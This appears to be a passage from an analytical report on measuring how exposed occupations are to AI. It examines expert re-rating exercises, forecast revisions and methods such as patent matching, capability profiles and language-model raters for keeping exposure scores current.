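In most other work, reliability remains a serious limit. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models of 2024 and 2025 reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. In late 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark trends with figures from inside AI companies. By his ratios, the length of task that AI completes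 80 percent of the time was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while a projection from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because real assignments may include a few that nobody could finish, and these reduce the task length at 80 percent success much more than at 50 percent.

Failures are also less random than a success rate implies. METR tested an agent using GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around the length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A worker who learns which tasks are in which group can get more from the tool than the average suggests.

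How many errors a task can tolerate now depends largely on how easily someone can catch them. Suppose that a task takes a person T minutes, the AI succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking its work takes c minutes. If the check catches every failure and the person then starts again from scratch, using the AI saves time on average when

c + (1 − p) × T < T, or simply c < p × T

With a 70 percent success rate on a 90-minute task, the AI saves time as long as writing the instructions and checking the output together take less than 63 minutes. That is easy when the output is a draft that an expert can read in ten minutes. The AI does not help when the only way to check an answer is to redo the work, or when a missed error could kill someone.

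### Explanation, change and physical work

In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell described programs that diagnosed pneumonia as well as expert doctors but were poor at explaining how. A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, but the same network generates the explanation, which may not describe what produced the decision.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A customer denied a refund may only want to know which rule applies, and can then look it up. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is an extreme case, since it is sufficient reason to accept the result even if nobody knows how the model found it. But a regulator who suspects that a bank's system turns down applicants because of their race needs to know what influenced the decision, and a plausible paragraph from the system doesn't establish that. The criterion therefore still holds for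 the regulator but now matters much less for the customer.

The requirement that a task should not change rapidly has also weakened. If a firm changes its refund policy on Monday, it can put the new policy in the model's instructions the same day instead of retraining the model, though this works only for changes that someone has noticed. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, models gave acceptable answers to most scenarios even though the scenarios were new. However, each scenario was a single problem with fixed facts, so the study provides little evidence about work in which conditions keep shifting or an opponent adapts, as fraudsters do.

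Progress in language models is poor evidence about the last criterion, dexterity and mobility. METR's tasks are mostly software, and the workers in the other study graded text. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family in that study, at 69 percent, but this covers only the work that can be done in writing, such as describing how to replace a pump. The initial screening left out 37 percent of O*NET tasks because a language model offered so little help with them, and predominantly physical tasks were the main example. Better robots could make this criterion less relevant even if language models did not improve.

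The rubric gives the surviving criteria surprisingly little weight, since feedback and error tolerance have only one statement each.

### Re-scoring with two statements changed

If better technology made every task more suitable by the same amount, all the scores would rise and the ranking would not change. Outdated statements affect some scores more than others, depending on how a rater answered them. The table shows this for two such statements, "Task does not require complex, abstract reasoning" and "Many components of the task can be completed in a second or less". All the ratings are invented, and those for customer complaints are the same as earlier.

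| Activity | Reasoning | One second | Sum of other 19 | Original score | Without the two | With the two reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter records in a database | 5 | 5 | 76 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
| Respond to customer complaints | 4 | 2 | 65 | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.38 |
| Write computer code | 1 | 1 | 66 | 3.24 | 3.47 | 3.62 |

Reversing a statement turns a rating of r into 6 − r, so the score changes by (6 − 2r)/21. A rating of 1 raises the score by 0.19, a rating of 5 lowers it by 0.19, and a rating of 3 leaves it unchanged. With both statements reversed, coding gains 0.38, more than a standard deviation of the activity scores, and overtakes complaints. Database entry loses 0.38, and the score for complaints stays the same because its two changes cancel out.

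Reversing the two statements goes too far as a description of current AI, because it implies that difficult reasoning makes a task more suitable. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that such reasoning is often no longer an obstacle. Leaving the statements out is easier to defend and is enough on its own to rank coding above complaints.

Dropping the two statements could change the ranking of occupations a lot because their scores are so close together. An occupation at the 25th percentile, with a score of 3.40, would rise to 3.55 if its activities averaged 2 on both statements, while one at the 75th percentile, with a score of 3.50, would fall to 3.45 if its activities averaged 4. The first would then rank above the second, although no rater had changed an answer. Jobs that involve a lot of analysis and programming would tend to move up. This fits the judgement of the AI experts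 in WORKBank, who in 2025 put computer programmers among the occupations that needed the least human involvement.

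## What happens when experts are asked again

Researchers can revise ratings by dropping a statement, which changes the formula but not the raters' answers, or by asking the raters again. Both rounds of SML ratings came from crowd workers, but several organisations have asked experts the same, or nearly the same, question about AI at different dates. The answers usually changed, but not always because AI had changed.

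### Why a score changes

Suppose that experts give a task a 2 in one year and a 4 a few years later. AI may have improved in the meantime. The experts may also have found out about systems that already existed when they gave the 2. Different people may have answered the second time, or the organisers may have reworded the question. The task itself may have changed too. As a rough sum:

change in score = technology + learning + panel + wording + task content

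Only the technology term measures progress in AI. The learning term means that the first score was already wrong when the experts gave it, so any study that used that score contained the error. Panel and wording effects give no information about AI or the work. Adding the terms together is a simplification because the causes can interact. For example, a new wording might confuse only new panel members.

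### An adult skills test in 2016 and 2021

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) is the best example of how to separate these causes. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests how well adults read and handle numbers. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and judged whether AI could answer each of the test's questions, choosing Yes, No or Maybe. In 2021, 11 experts, six of whom had taken part in 2016, rated the literacy and numeracy questions online and then discussed the results for four hours. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning later rated the numeracy questions too.

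The second time, experts used a different scale, rating their confidence that AI could answer a question as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The OECD counted 75 and 100 percent as Yes and 0 and 25 percent as No. In both years, a question counted as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion said Yes.

| Share of questions AI could answer | 2016 | 2021 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
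| Literacy, full panels | 55% | 80% | +25 |
| Literacy, the six repeat experts | 48% | 85% | +37 |
| Numeracy, full panels | about 80% | 66% | −14 |
| Harder numeracy questions (level 3), repeat experts | 54% | 93% | +39 |
| Hardest numeracy questions (level 4 and above), repeat experts | 20% | 60% | +40 |

The literacy result is easy to believe because pretrained language models such as GPT and BERT appeared in 2018, and five of the six experts who took part both times raised their ratings. The rise was smaller for the full panels, partly because the five people who left had given middling to high ratings, while two of the five newcomers gave the lowest ratings of 2021. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The OECD reports a p-value of 0.05 for the change among the six, but it used a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.10. The language models themselves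 are stronger evidence of real progress than six people's ratings.

The numeracy result can't be right as it stands, since AI did not get worse at arithmetic between 2016 and 2021.

### Working through the numeracy scores

The OECD published each repeat expert's average rating, which is roughly the percentage of numeracy questions that he thought AI could answer.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Change |
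|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51 | 98 | +47 |
| Art Graesser | 21 | 59 | +38 |
| Ernest Davis | 19 | 48 | +29 |
| Jim Spohrer | 91 | 98 | +7 |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98 | 95 | −3 |
| Vasile Rus | 70 | 2 | −68 |
| Average | 58 | 67 | +8 |

With the same panel, the fall of 14 points becomes a rise of 8. The change of panel evidently explains much of the fall, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first counts majorities and the second averages ratings.

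Rus explained to the OECD that he had assumed a more general system in 2021 than in 2016. The new instructions asked experts to imagine a single system that would take the whole test. Some took this to mean a system that could reason about all kinds of problems as flexibly as a person, while others pictured a separate narrow program for each kind of question. Without Rus, the average rises 24 points, from 56 to 80. His reading of the instructions therefore reduces the average gain by about 15 points, to 8.

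Leaving him out is not entirely fair. His reinterpretation of the question was large enough to need an explanation, but other experts may have reinterpreted it in the opposite direction without mentioning it.

The remaining 24 points are also doubtful as a measure of change in technology. An expert who would have said Maybe in 2016 could choose 75 percent in 2021, which counted as Yes. The share of numeracy questions with at least three uncertain answers fell from about half to 18 percent, as one would expect if the new scale had turned uncertain answers into definite ones. But the share for literacy stayed at about 40 percent under the same change of scale, so the scale can't fully explain the fall in numeracy. In discussion, the experts suggested that AI's numeracy had probably not changed much since 2016. If they were right, most of the 24 points came from learning or from the new question,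 though the ratings alone can't confirm this.

The four specialists in mathematical reasoning got more information about the test and clearer instructions. They largely agreed about what AI could do, but their ratings still differed. Three gave middling to high ratings because they thought a year of engineering would be enough to build a system that passed. The fourth gave low ratings because he considered only current AI, although he too expected it to succeed within a year. The OECD concluded that its instructions needed a shorter time frame.

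### Designs that separate the causes

Asking the same people again removes only the effect of a changed panel. An anchor item, a question kept identical in every round, removes the effects of changed wording and task content. School examiners similarly put a few old questions into a new exam to find out whether this year's pupils are better or the exam is easier.

When organisers revise the rubric, they can ask the panel to use both the old and new versions for one round. Suppose a panel gave a task 3.0 in 2021, and in 2026 the same people give it 3.6 on the old rubric and 3.9 on the new one. The new rubric accounts for 0.3 of the rise, and the other 0.6 comes from changes in technology or from what the raters have learned. When the panel's membership changes, outgoing and incoming members can likewise rate the same items at the same date.

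| Design | What it isolates or removes | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Same panel, new question | Removes the panel effect | Technology, learning, wording, task content |
| New panel, anchor items | Removes wording and task content | Technology, learning, panel |
| Same panel, anchor items | Removes all three | Technology and learning |
| Old and new questions in one round | Measures the wording effect | Technology and learning |
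| Old and new panels in one round | Measures the panel effect | Technology and learning |
| Same panel re-rates an old system that has not changed | Measures learning | Learning and hindsight |

Learning is the hardest cause to isolate, because experts learn about AI while AI improves. One solution would be to have them rate the same 2021 system again in 2026. The system would not have improved, so a higher rating would mean they had underestimated it, or that hindsight now made its abilities seem obvious. None of the exercises described here included such a test.

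Most statements in the SML rubric describe the work rather than the machine, so their ratings should stay the same unless the activity changes. These statements could therefore serve as anchor items for checking whether raters are consistent over time. Questions about what AI can do, like the OECD's, can't serve this purpose because the right answers change as the technology improves.

### Surveys of AI researchers

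In the longest-running series of surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do various things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares rounds from 2016, 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical in the three rounds, so most of the survey consists of anchor items.

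| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which experts expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved by one year in the six years to 2022, and then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. The wording of the question did not change. The 2023 survey went to researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but those from the original two had much the same opinions as the rest. The remaining explanations are new technology and researchers learning more about what already existed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, but language models had already been improving for several years, so part of the shift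 was probably researchers catching up with earlier progress.

The gap between the second and third rows matters for anyone who scores occupations by their tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, yet in 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart. Grace and her co-authors do not know why. Respondents answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations, and this may have made them more cautious. The form of the question also had a large effect. Researchers who were given a probability and named the year put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who were given a year and named the probability put it 34 years away. Every round of the survey uses both forms, so this 17-year difference does not distort the trend, but it is larger than the 13-year shift.

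Forecasts for individual tasks moved less. Between 2022 and 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, however, only 3 of 18 tasks had moved earlier and 15 later. Part of this apparent growth in pessimism, during a period of rapid progress, comes from how the question was asked. The researchers kept old tasks on the list whether or not AI had already done them, and asked respondents how far away each task was. Respondents could not give a negative number of years, so the 2023 survey could not produce a date before 2023. Any task that respondents in 2016 had expected by 2021, such as winning at poker, was bound to move later, even if AI had done it in 2019.

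Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a related survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Among these 49, the predicted date for machines doing every task moved from 2062 to 2076. Following the same people is the better design in principle, but the shift was not statistically significant, because a panel this small, with such wide disagreement, can easily move 14 years by chance. A fresh sample of researchers, who answered a slightly different question, gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample.

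The 2019 survey also reworded its questions about individual tasks. Researchers in 2016 estimated when a task would be *feasible* for a leading laboratory, while those in 2019 estimated when somebody would have *achieved* it and made it public, which can only come later. The forecasts still moved earlier for 13 of 18 tasks. The date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for doing well in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. The new wording should have made these dates later, so it cannot explain why they moved earlier. Where dates did move later, the wording, a change of opinion or both could be responsible.

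The forecast dates also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers must fit a probability curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For the 2016 answers, Grace and her co-authors average the probabilities for each year and get 2061, while Zhang and colleagues take the median of the curves' parameters and get 2058. This three-year difference between methods is larger than the one-year change in the forecast after six years of new evidence.

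Another round took place in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that its results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* The journal article, published in October 2025, covers the surveys only up to 2023.

### When the whole method changes

Two well-known measures of exposure have also had second versions, but neither repeated its first exercise.

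In 2013, Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers in Oxford, labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing those whose labels they felt most confident about. A statistical model then extended the labels to 702 occupations, which led to the widely quoted estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk. A decade later, they published a reappraisal of the reasons behind the labels, especially the view that creative and social intelligence were obstacles to automation. They argued that generative AI had weakened both obstacles, though much less for work that people do face to face. They did not label the 70 occupations again, so the reappraisal does not measure how much their judgement had changed.

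Relabelling the 70 occupations would take little work, and the 2013 answers are on record. But these occupations would make a biased set of anchor items, because Frey and Osborne picked cases that seemed clear in 2013, and opinion has probably changed most on the cases that were already in doubt.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has published two indices of exposure to generative AI. For the 2023 index, its researchers had GPT-4 score the tasks in an international classification of occupations. For the 2025 revision, they surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland about a much more detailed list of tasks, had experts review the ratings, and used a language model to extend them to the remaining tasks. The first index put 2.3 percent of world employment in jobs with high potential for automation, and the second put 3.3 percent in its highest category of exposure.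 The increase can't be attributed to better AI, because the raters, the task list and the categories all changed between the two indices.

Clerical work came out as the most exposed in both ILO indices, even though they used different raters and different task lists. The complete change of method makes the levels hard to compare, but the agreement is some evidence that the ranking is right, because it is less likely to be an accident of the raters or the tasks.

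### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which can follow the same people for years. Every month the panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the first question the panel answered twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

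The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
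| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question both times, so neither wording nor turnover explains the rise. Although the average rose, individual answers moved in both directions. Over the same nine months of news about AI, 15 percent of participants went up by more than a full level and 11 percent went down by more than a level. Some of this movement may be carelessness, because people rarely answer a vague question the same way twice, even if their views have not changed. Asking some of the panel again after two weeks would show how much of the movement is noise.

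More concrete questions need care too. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), criticises a question about scenarios for 2030. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, and the institute reported the average as a probability, such as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23 percent while giving rapid progress no chance. If a later round asked for probabilities directly, the answers could shift a lot even if nobody had changed their mind.

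### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the experts' forecasts can now be checked against events. In 2016, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of beating professional game testers at Atari video games by late 2033. In autumn 2019, they brought the date forward to 2024. DeepMind's Agent57 reached the human benchmark in March 2020, about six months after the revised forecast. The date forecast for poker was closer, about two years too late.

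These examples are a biased selection that makes experts look too cautious, because a forecast for a task that AI has already done can only have been right or too late. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer check by counting all the tasks. The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would achieve about 3.9 of them by January 2022, and it achieved two. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and it achieved one. Both differences could be due to chance, but if anything, the experts expected slightly too much.

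The standing panel's short-range forecasts, by contrast, have looked too cautious. In April and May 2026, its experts estimated the length of software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. (METR's usual figures are much higher because they require only 50 percent success.) In the institute's earlier *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted a top score of 14 percent on a hard coding benchmark for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but a model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

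Forecasts about AI outside the laboratory have been both too low and too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents may not be typical of experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the questions as tracking a particular view of the future, in which AI speeds up AI research.

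In 2016, three of the OECD's experts also predicted that AI would be able to answer 40 percent of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026. This was less than the full panel thought AI could already answer, because these three were the most sceptical about numeracy. In 2021, the new panel predicted 100 percent by 2026. The six repeat experts already put the figure at 60 percent in 2021, so the earlier forecast was probably too low. The later forecast covered five years instead of ten, and the experts remarked that they were used to thinking three to five years ahead because they do so in grant applications.

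Other forecasts are too vague to check. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and that the figure would reach 40 percent by 2023. Nobody can say whether the forecast was right, because there was no fixed list of tasks. A forecast about named O*NET tasks would have been much easier to check.

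Experts therefore err in both directions, but their largest recent errors about what AI can do have come from expecting progress to be too slow. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts, finds that every group has moved its estimates earlier in recent years. People who make full use of the evidence should move their forecasts later about as often as earlier, because they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the experts adjusted too little each time. The agreement among the five groups is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all of them were reacting to the same few systems.

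### Whether experts come to agree

Between 2016 and 2021, disagreement among experts in the OECD exercise shrank slightly for literacy and grew for numeracy. The average majority on a literacy question rose from 75 to 78 percent of the experts with a definite opinion. On numeracy, it fell from 74 to 62 percent, even though far fewer experts said they were unsure. The OECD suggests that there was little research on the subject to disagree about in 2016, but that by 2021 there was plenty, and experts could draw confident but opposite conclusions from it.

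The surveys of AI researchers show no convergence either. The margin of error around the average date narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and her co-authors attribute this to a larger number of respondents, not to closer agreement among their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the standing panel's expert forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. On the one question the panel has answered twice, there was some movement towards agreement. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level rose from 38 to 53 percent, and the gap between experts and superforecasters halved, although the gap between experts and the public widened.

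Persistent disagreement makes it risky to change the panel. In 2016, the six repeat experts' average ratings on numeracy had a standard deviation of 34 points. If a panel of 11 disagreed that much and the organisers replaced five members at random, the typical change in the panel's average would be

34 × √(2 × 5) / 11 ≈ 10 points

without anyone changing their mind and without any progress in AI. With 110 experts and 50 replacements, the typical change would be about 3 points. A small panel therefore needs to keep its members, while a large survey can afford to draw a new sample each time, as long as it draws it in the same way.

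## Ways of keeping exposure scores current

A small panel can re-rate a hundred test questions in a day or two, but O*NET has more than 2,000 work activities and about 18,000 tasks. Researchers who want current scores for every occupation therefore have to decide how much of the rating to repeat and whether people need to do it.

| Method | What researchers renew each time | Main cost | Main weakness |
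|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the human rating | The rubric and all the ratings | Hundreds of thousands of paid answers | Slow, and new raters make comparison hard |
| Rate the work and the AI separately | Mostly the ratings of AI | Testing each new system | Broad abilities hide differences between tasks |
| Match tasks to patents | The list of patents | Computing time | Patents come late, and some systems have none |
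| Use language models as raters | The rubric, the models and the evidence | Computing time | Nobody has checked the labels independently |
| Use records of what people do with AI | The records | Access to a provider's data | One provider's customers are not the whole workforce |

### Repeating the human ratings

The SML researchers have repeated their ratings at least once, publishing the new round in 2019. That was three years before ChatGPT, so the scores cannot reflect what language models do now. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab later announced a larger project, WorldSML, which would apply the rubric to ten main sectors of the economy and develop similar rubrics for other technologies. The lab's undated description of the project gives no new scores. Daniel Rock, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, helped to write a new rubric for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* instead of revising the old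 one.

In a full round, seven raters each answer 23 questions about 2,069 work activities, which comes to about 333,000 answers. At an assumed five cents per answer, that would cost about $17,000, which a research group can afford. The bigger problem is time, because AI may improve a lot before the ratings are published. If the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and a rating project that takes a year from first draft to publication would describe systems far behind the current ones.

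Researchers could avoid most of the effort by keeping the old answers about features of the work and collecting new ones only where the rubric has changed. They might add, for example, the statement "A person can check the output much faster than produce it", because ease of checking now matters so much. Collecting seven ratings of each activity on that statement would require about 14,500 answers, or 4 percent of a full round. However, the old answers would still contain any errors the crowd workers made, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give the new statement.

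### Rating the work and the AI separately

Most SML statements describe the work, but the scoring formula contains a fixed assumption about the technology. In *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) kept the description of the work separate from the assessment of the technology. They used the method to estimate which occupations' descriptions had changed most because of advances in AI between 2010 and 2015, and checked the estimates against the official 2016 update of those descriptions.

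Their later dataset, *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), links ten applications of AI, such as speech recognition and language modelling, with the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. Felten and colleagues used crowd-sourced ratings for these links. O*NET supplies the prevalence of each ability in each occupation. In simplified form, the calculation is

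exposure of ability j = Σ p(i) × r(i, j), summed over the applications i

exposure of an occupation = Σ w(j) × exposure of ability j, summed over the abilities j

where p(i) is the weight or progress of application i, r(i, j) is how closely it relates to ability j, and w(j) is the ability's share in the occupation.

Suppose that language modelling has a link of 0.9 with written comprehension and 0 with manual dexterity, while image recognition has links of 0.2 and 0.3 with the same two abilities. If both applications have a weight of 1, the abilities have exposures of 1.1 and 0.3. An editor whose work is 80 percent comprehension and 20 percent dexterity scores 0.94, and a tailor with the opposite mix scores 0.46. If language modelling improves enough to double its weight, the editor's score rises to 1.66 and the tailor's to 0.64. Changing that one weight updates both scores, and it would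 update the scores of 800 occupations in the same way.

The researchers have since calculated separate scores for language modelling and image generation. Telemarketers scored highest for language modelling and interior designers for image generation.

There are only 520 links between applications and abilities, so even rating them all again would take little work. But the links can go out of date too. Someone who judged in 2021 how closely language modelling relates to mathematical reasoning would probably give a different answer now. The abilities are also broad. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of "information ordering", which covers both designing a complex database and putting files in alphabetical order. An index built on abilities treats these as the same ability, however current its ratings of AI are.

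Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, measured what AI systems can do by testing them. They collected 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and used two language models to rate how much each question demands of 18 cognitive capabilities, from 0 (not required) to 5 (very high). They dropped two capabilities on which the models' ratings did not agree and merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one capability tended to demand others as well.

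For each capability, the method compares the system's level, c, with the question's demand, D:

margin = c − D

Larger margins make a correct answer more likely. The smallest margins matter most, since a system that can't plan will fail a planning question however good its vocabulary is. The researchers know the demands and which answers were right, so they can estimate c from these.

For the work side, they surveyed 539 people in six broad kinds of job and kept 410 of the responses. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity. At about 30 minutes per person, the 410 responses took roughly 205 hours. A system's suitability for an activity is then

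log S = Σ w(k) × c(k), summed over the capabilities k

where w(k) is the capability's share of the points.

On a hypothetical activity that depends equally on planning actions and integrating information, Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 3.72, the average of its estimated levels for the two (2.37 and 5.06). Gemini 3.1 Pro, with levels of 4.25 and 4.90, would score 4.58. A firm that switches from one to the other can update its scores without surveying its employees again. Prunty and his co-authors argue that this uses expert judgement where it is most reliable, because workers know what their own work requires better than they can predict how an unfamiliar system will behave.

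Prunty and colleagues found that scores differed much more between AI systems than between activities. People gave most of their points to much the same capabilities whatever the activity, so Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18, with scores between about 4.1 and 4.6. Such scores help a firm choose a system, but they are less useful for an occupational index, which has to distinguish between kinds of work.

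The survey also measured how important each capability is, not how much of it the work requires. A receptionist and a court interpreter might both give 40 points to language, although the interpreter needs far more of it. The researchers tested models without tools, mostly on text. The models' weakest capability was object permanence, or keeping track of things that are out of sight, but a working agent could use software to do this. No question in the set required the highest level of any capability, so as systems improve, researchers will have to find and rate harder questions as well as rerun the old ones.

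### Matching tasks to patents

Septiandri and colleagues avoided asking anyone to judge the technology by using 24,758 American AI patents from 2015 to 2022. A language model converted the title and abstract of each patent, and each of 17,879 O*NET tasks, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. This improves on matching pairs of words, because it takes account of word order and of the different meanings a word can have. A computer then compared about 443 million pairs of tasks and patents and kept the closest patent for each task:

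a(t) = highest similarity between task t and any patent

A task counts as affected if its a(t) is above the 90th percentile for all tasks, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected. Cardiovascular technologists had the highest score, 0.64, with 16 of 25 tasks affected.

Because patents are dated, the method can show which tasks became exposed and when. In the most affected healthcare occupations, eight more tasks became exposed in 2016 but only one in 2019. In information technology, the number of newly exposed tasks rose from zero to six over the same period. Adding another year of patents takes little work, and the data and code are public.

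However, the cut-off makes the scores hard to update. If researchers recalculate the 90th percentile each time, a tenth of all tasks will always count as affected, no matter how much AI improves. If they keep the old cut-off, scores can never fall, because adding a patent can't lower a task's highest similarity. Scores would rise even if nobody built the systems described in the new patents.

A high similarity can also be misleading. One task for operators of computer-controlled machine tools is to change machine programs and enter new specifications. Its closest match, with a similarity of 0.837, was a patent for registering changes to a network in a blockchain ledger, and the match counted as an effect of AI on the task.

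The larger problem is that firms leave some inventions unpatented and patent others late. Septiandri and his co-authors acknowledge that some firms keep inventions secret, that others patent systems they never intend to build, and that their data do not capture large language models. Proofreaders ranked among the 20 least affected occupations, which is hard to believe when AI now corrects text for millions of people. Brokerage clerks were also in the bottom 20, although they have one of the highest SML scores. Patents are better evidence of when inventors became interested in a kind of work than of what AI can do in it today.

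### Language models as raters

In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 sort tasks into categories E0 to E3, based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes. In 2026, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi kept the categories but changed the system that raters should imagine.

| Category | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | A language model does not halve the time | An AI agent does not halve the time, often because the work is physical or in person |
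| E1, direct exposure | A language model alone halves it | An agent with a web browser and ordinary office software halves it |
| E2, exposure through software | Extra software built on the model could halve it | Deeper links to a firm's internal systems or data could halve it |
| E3, exposure through images | The ability to handle images is also needed | Understanding images or video removes the main obstacle |

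The 2023 instructions described models like those then available through ChatGPT, which came from the GPT-3.5 family. The published machine labels are therefore GPT-4's ratings of what slightly older models could do. These exposure ratings were generally higher for better-paid occupations, unlike the 2019 SML scores.

People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 for 80.8 percent of tasks, but the correlation between their answers was only 0.223. Agreement can be high while correlation is low because E1 is rare. If people put 15 percent of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 put 13.5 percent there, which is close to the published shares, choosing at random at those rates would produce agreement on 76 percent of tasks, mostly ones that neither put in E1. At the same rates, 80.8 percent agreement means that both put about 4.6 percent of tasks in E1, so people agreed with only about a third of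 GPT-4's E1 labels.

They agreed much more often on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software (82.1 percent agreement, with a correlation of 0.654). So most of the difficulty was in deciding whether a language model was enough by itself. Even here the ratings were not fully independent, because Eloundou and her co-authors had adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its answers matched a sample of their own.

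Machine raters are useful because they can redo every rating whenever the rubric changes. For their November 2026 index, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues used seven models that anyone can download, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Rating 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks took 131,572 answers. In later updates, the models need to re-rate only tasks for which the available evidence has changed. The researchers keep each dated release, so anyone can compare two releases task by task.

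The seven models' judgements are not independent, however. Three of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and all seven probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions. They are also much smaller than the leading systems whose abilities they judge, and Mouchel and his co-authors suspect this may make them too cautious.

### Stable labels and correct labels

A language model can also label the same task differently depending on its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. At zero it always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it sometimes picks others. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed more than 20 percent of the labels, or over 3,700 of 18,796, although neither the tasks nor AI itself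 had changed.

They then gave the models evidence to work from. For each task, a search program picked out relevant passages from about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. The models also received survey data about the occupation, such as how often its workers talk face to face, and instructions for reasoning about the task. With this material, the same temperature change altered fewer than 1.6 percent of labels, or about 300.

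This stability is an improvement, because labels that change at random are no use for comparing one year with the next. Like high agreement between human raters, it rules out one source of error, but it is not evidence that the labels are right. A model told to answer E0 every time would be perfectly stable. Here, the models read the same passages at both temperatures, so a misleading article would push them towards the same wrong answer both times.

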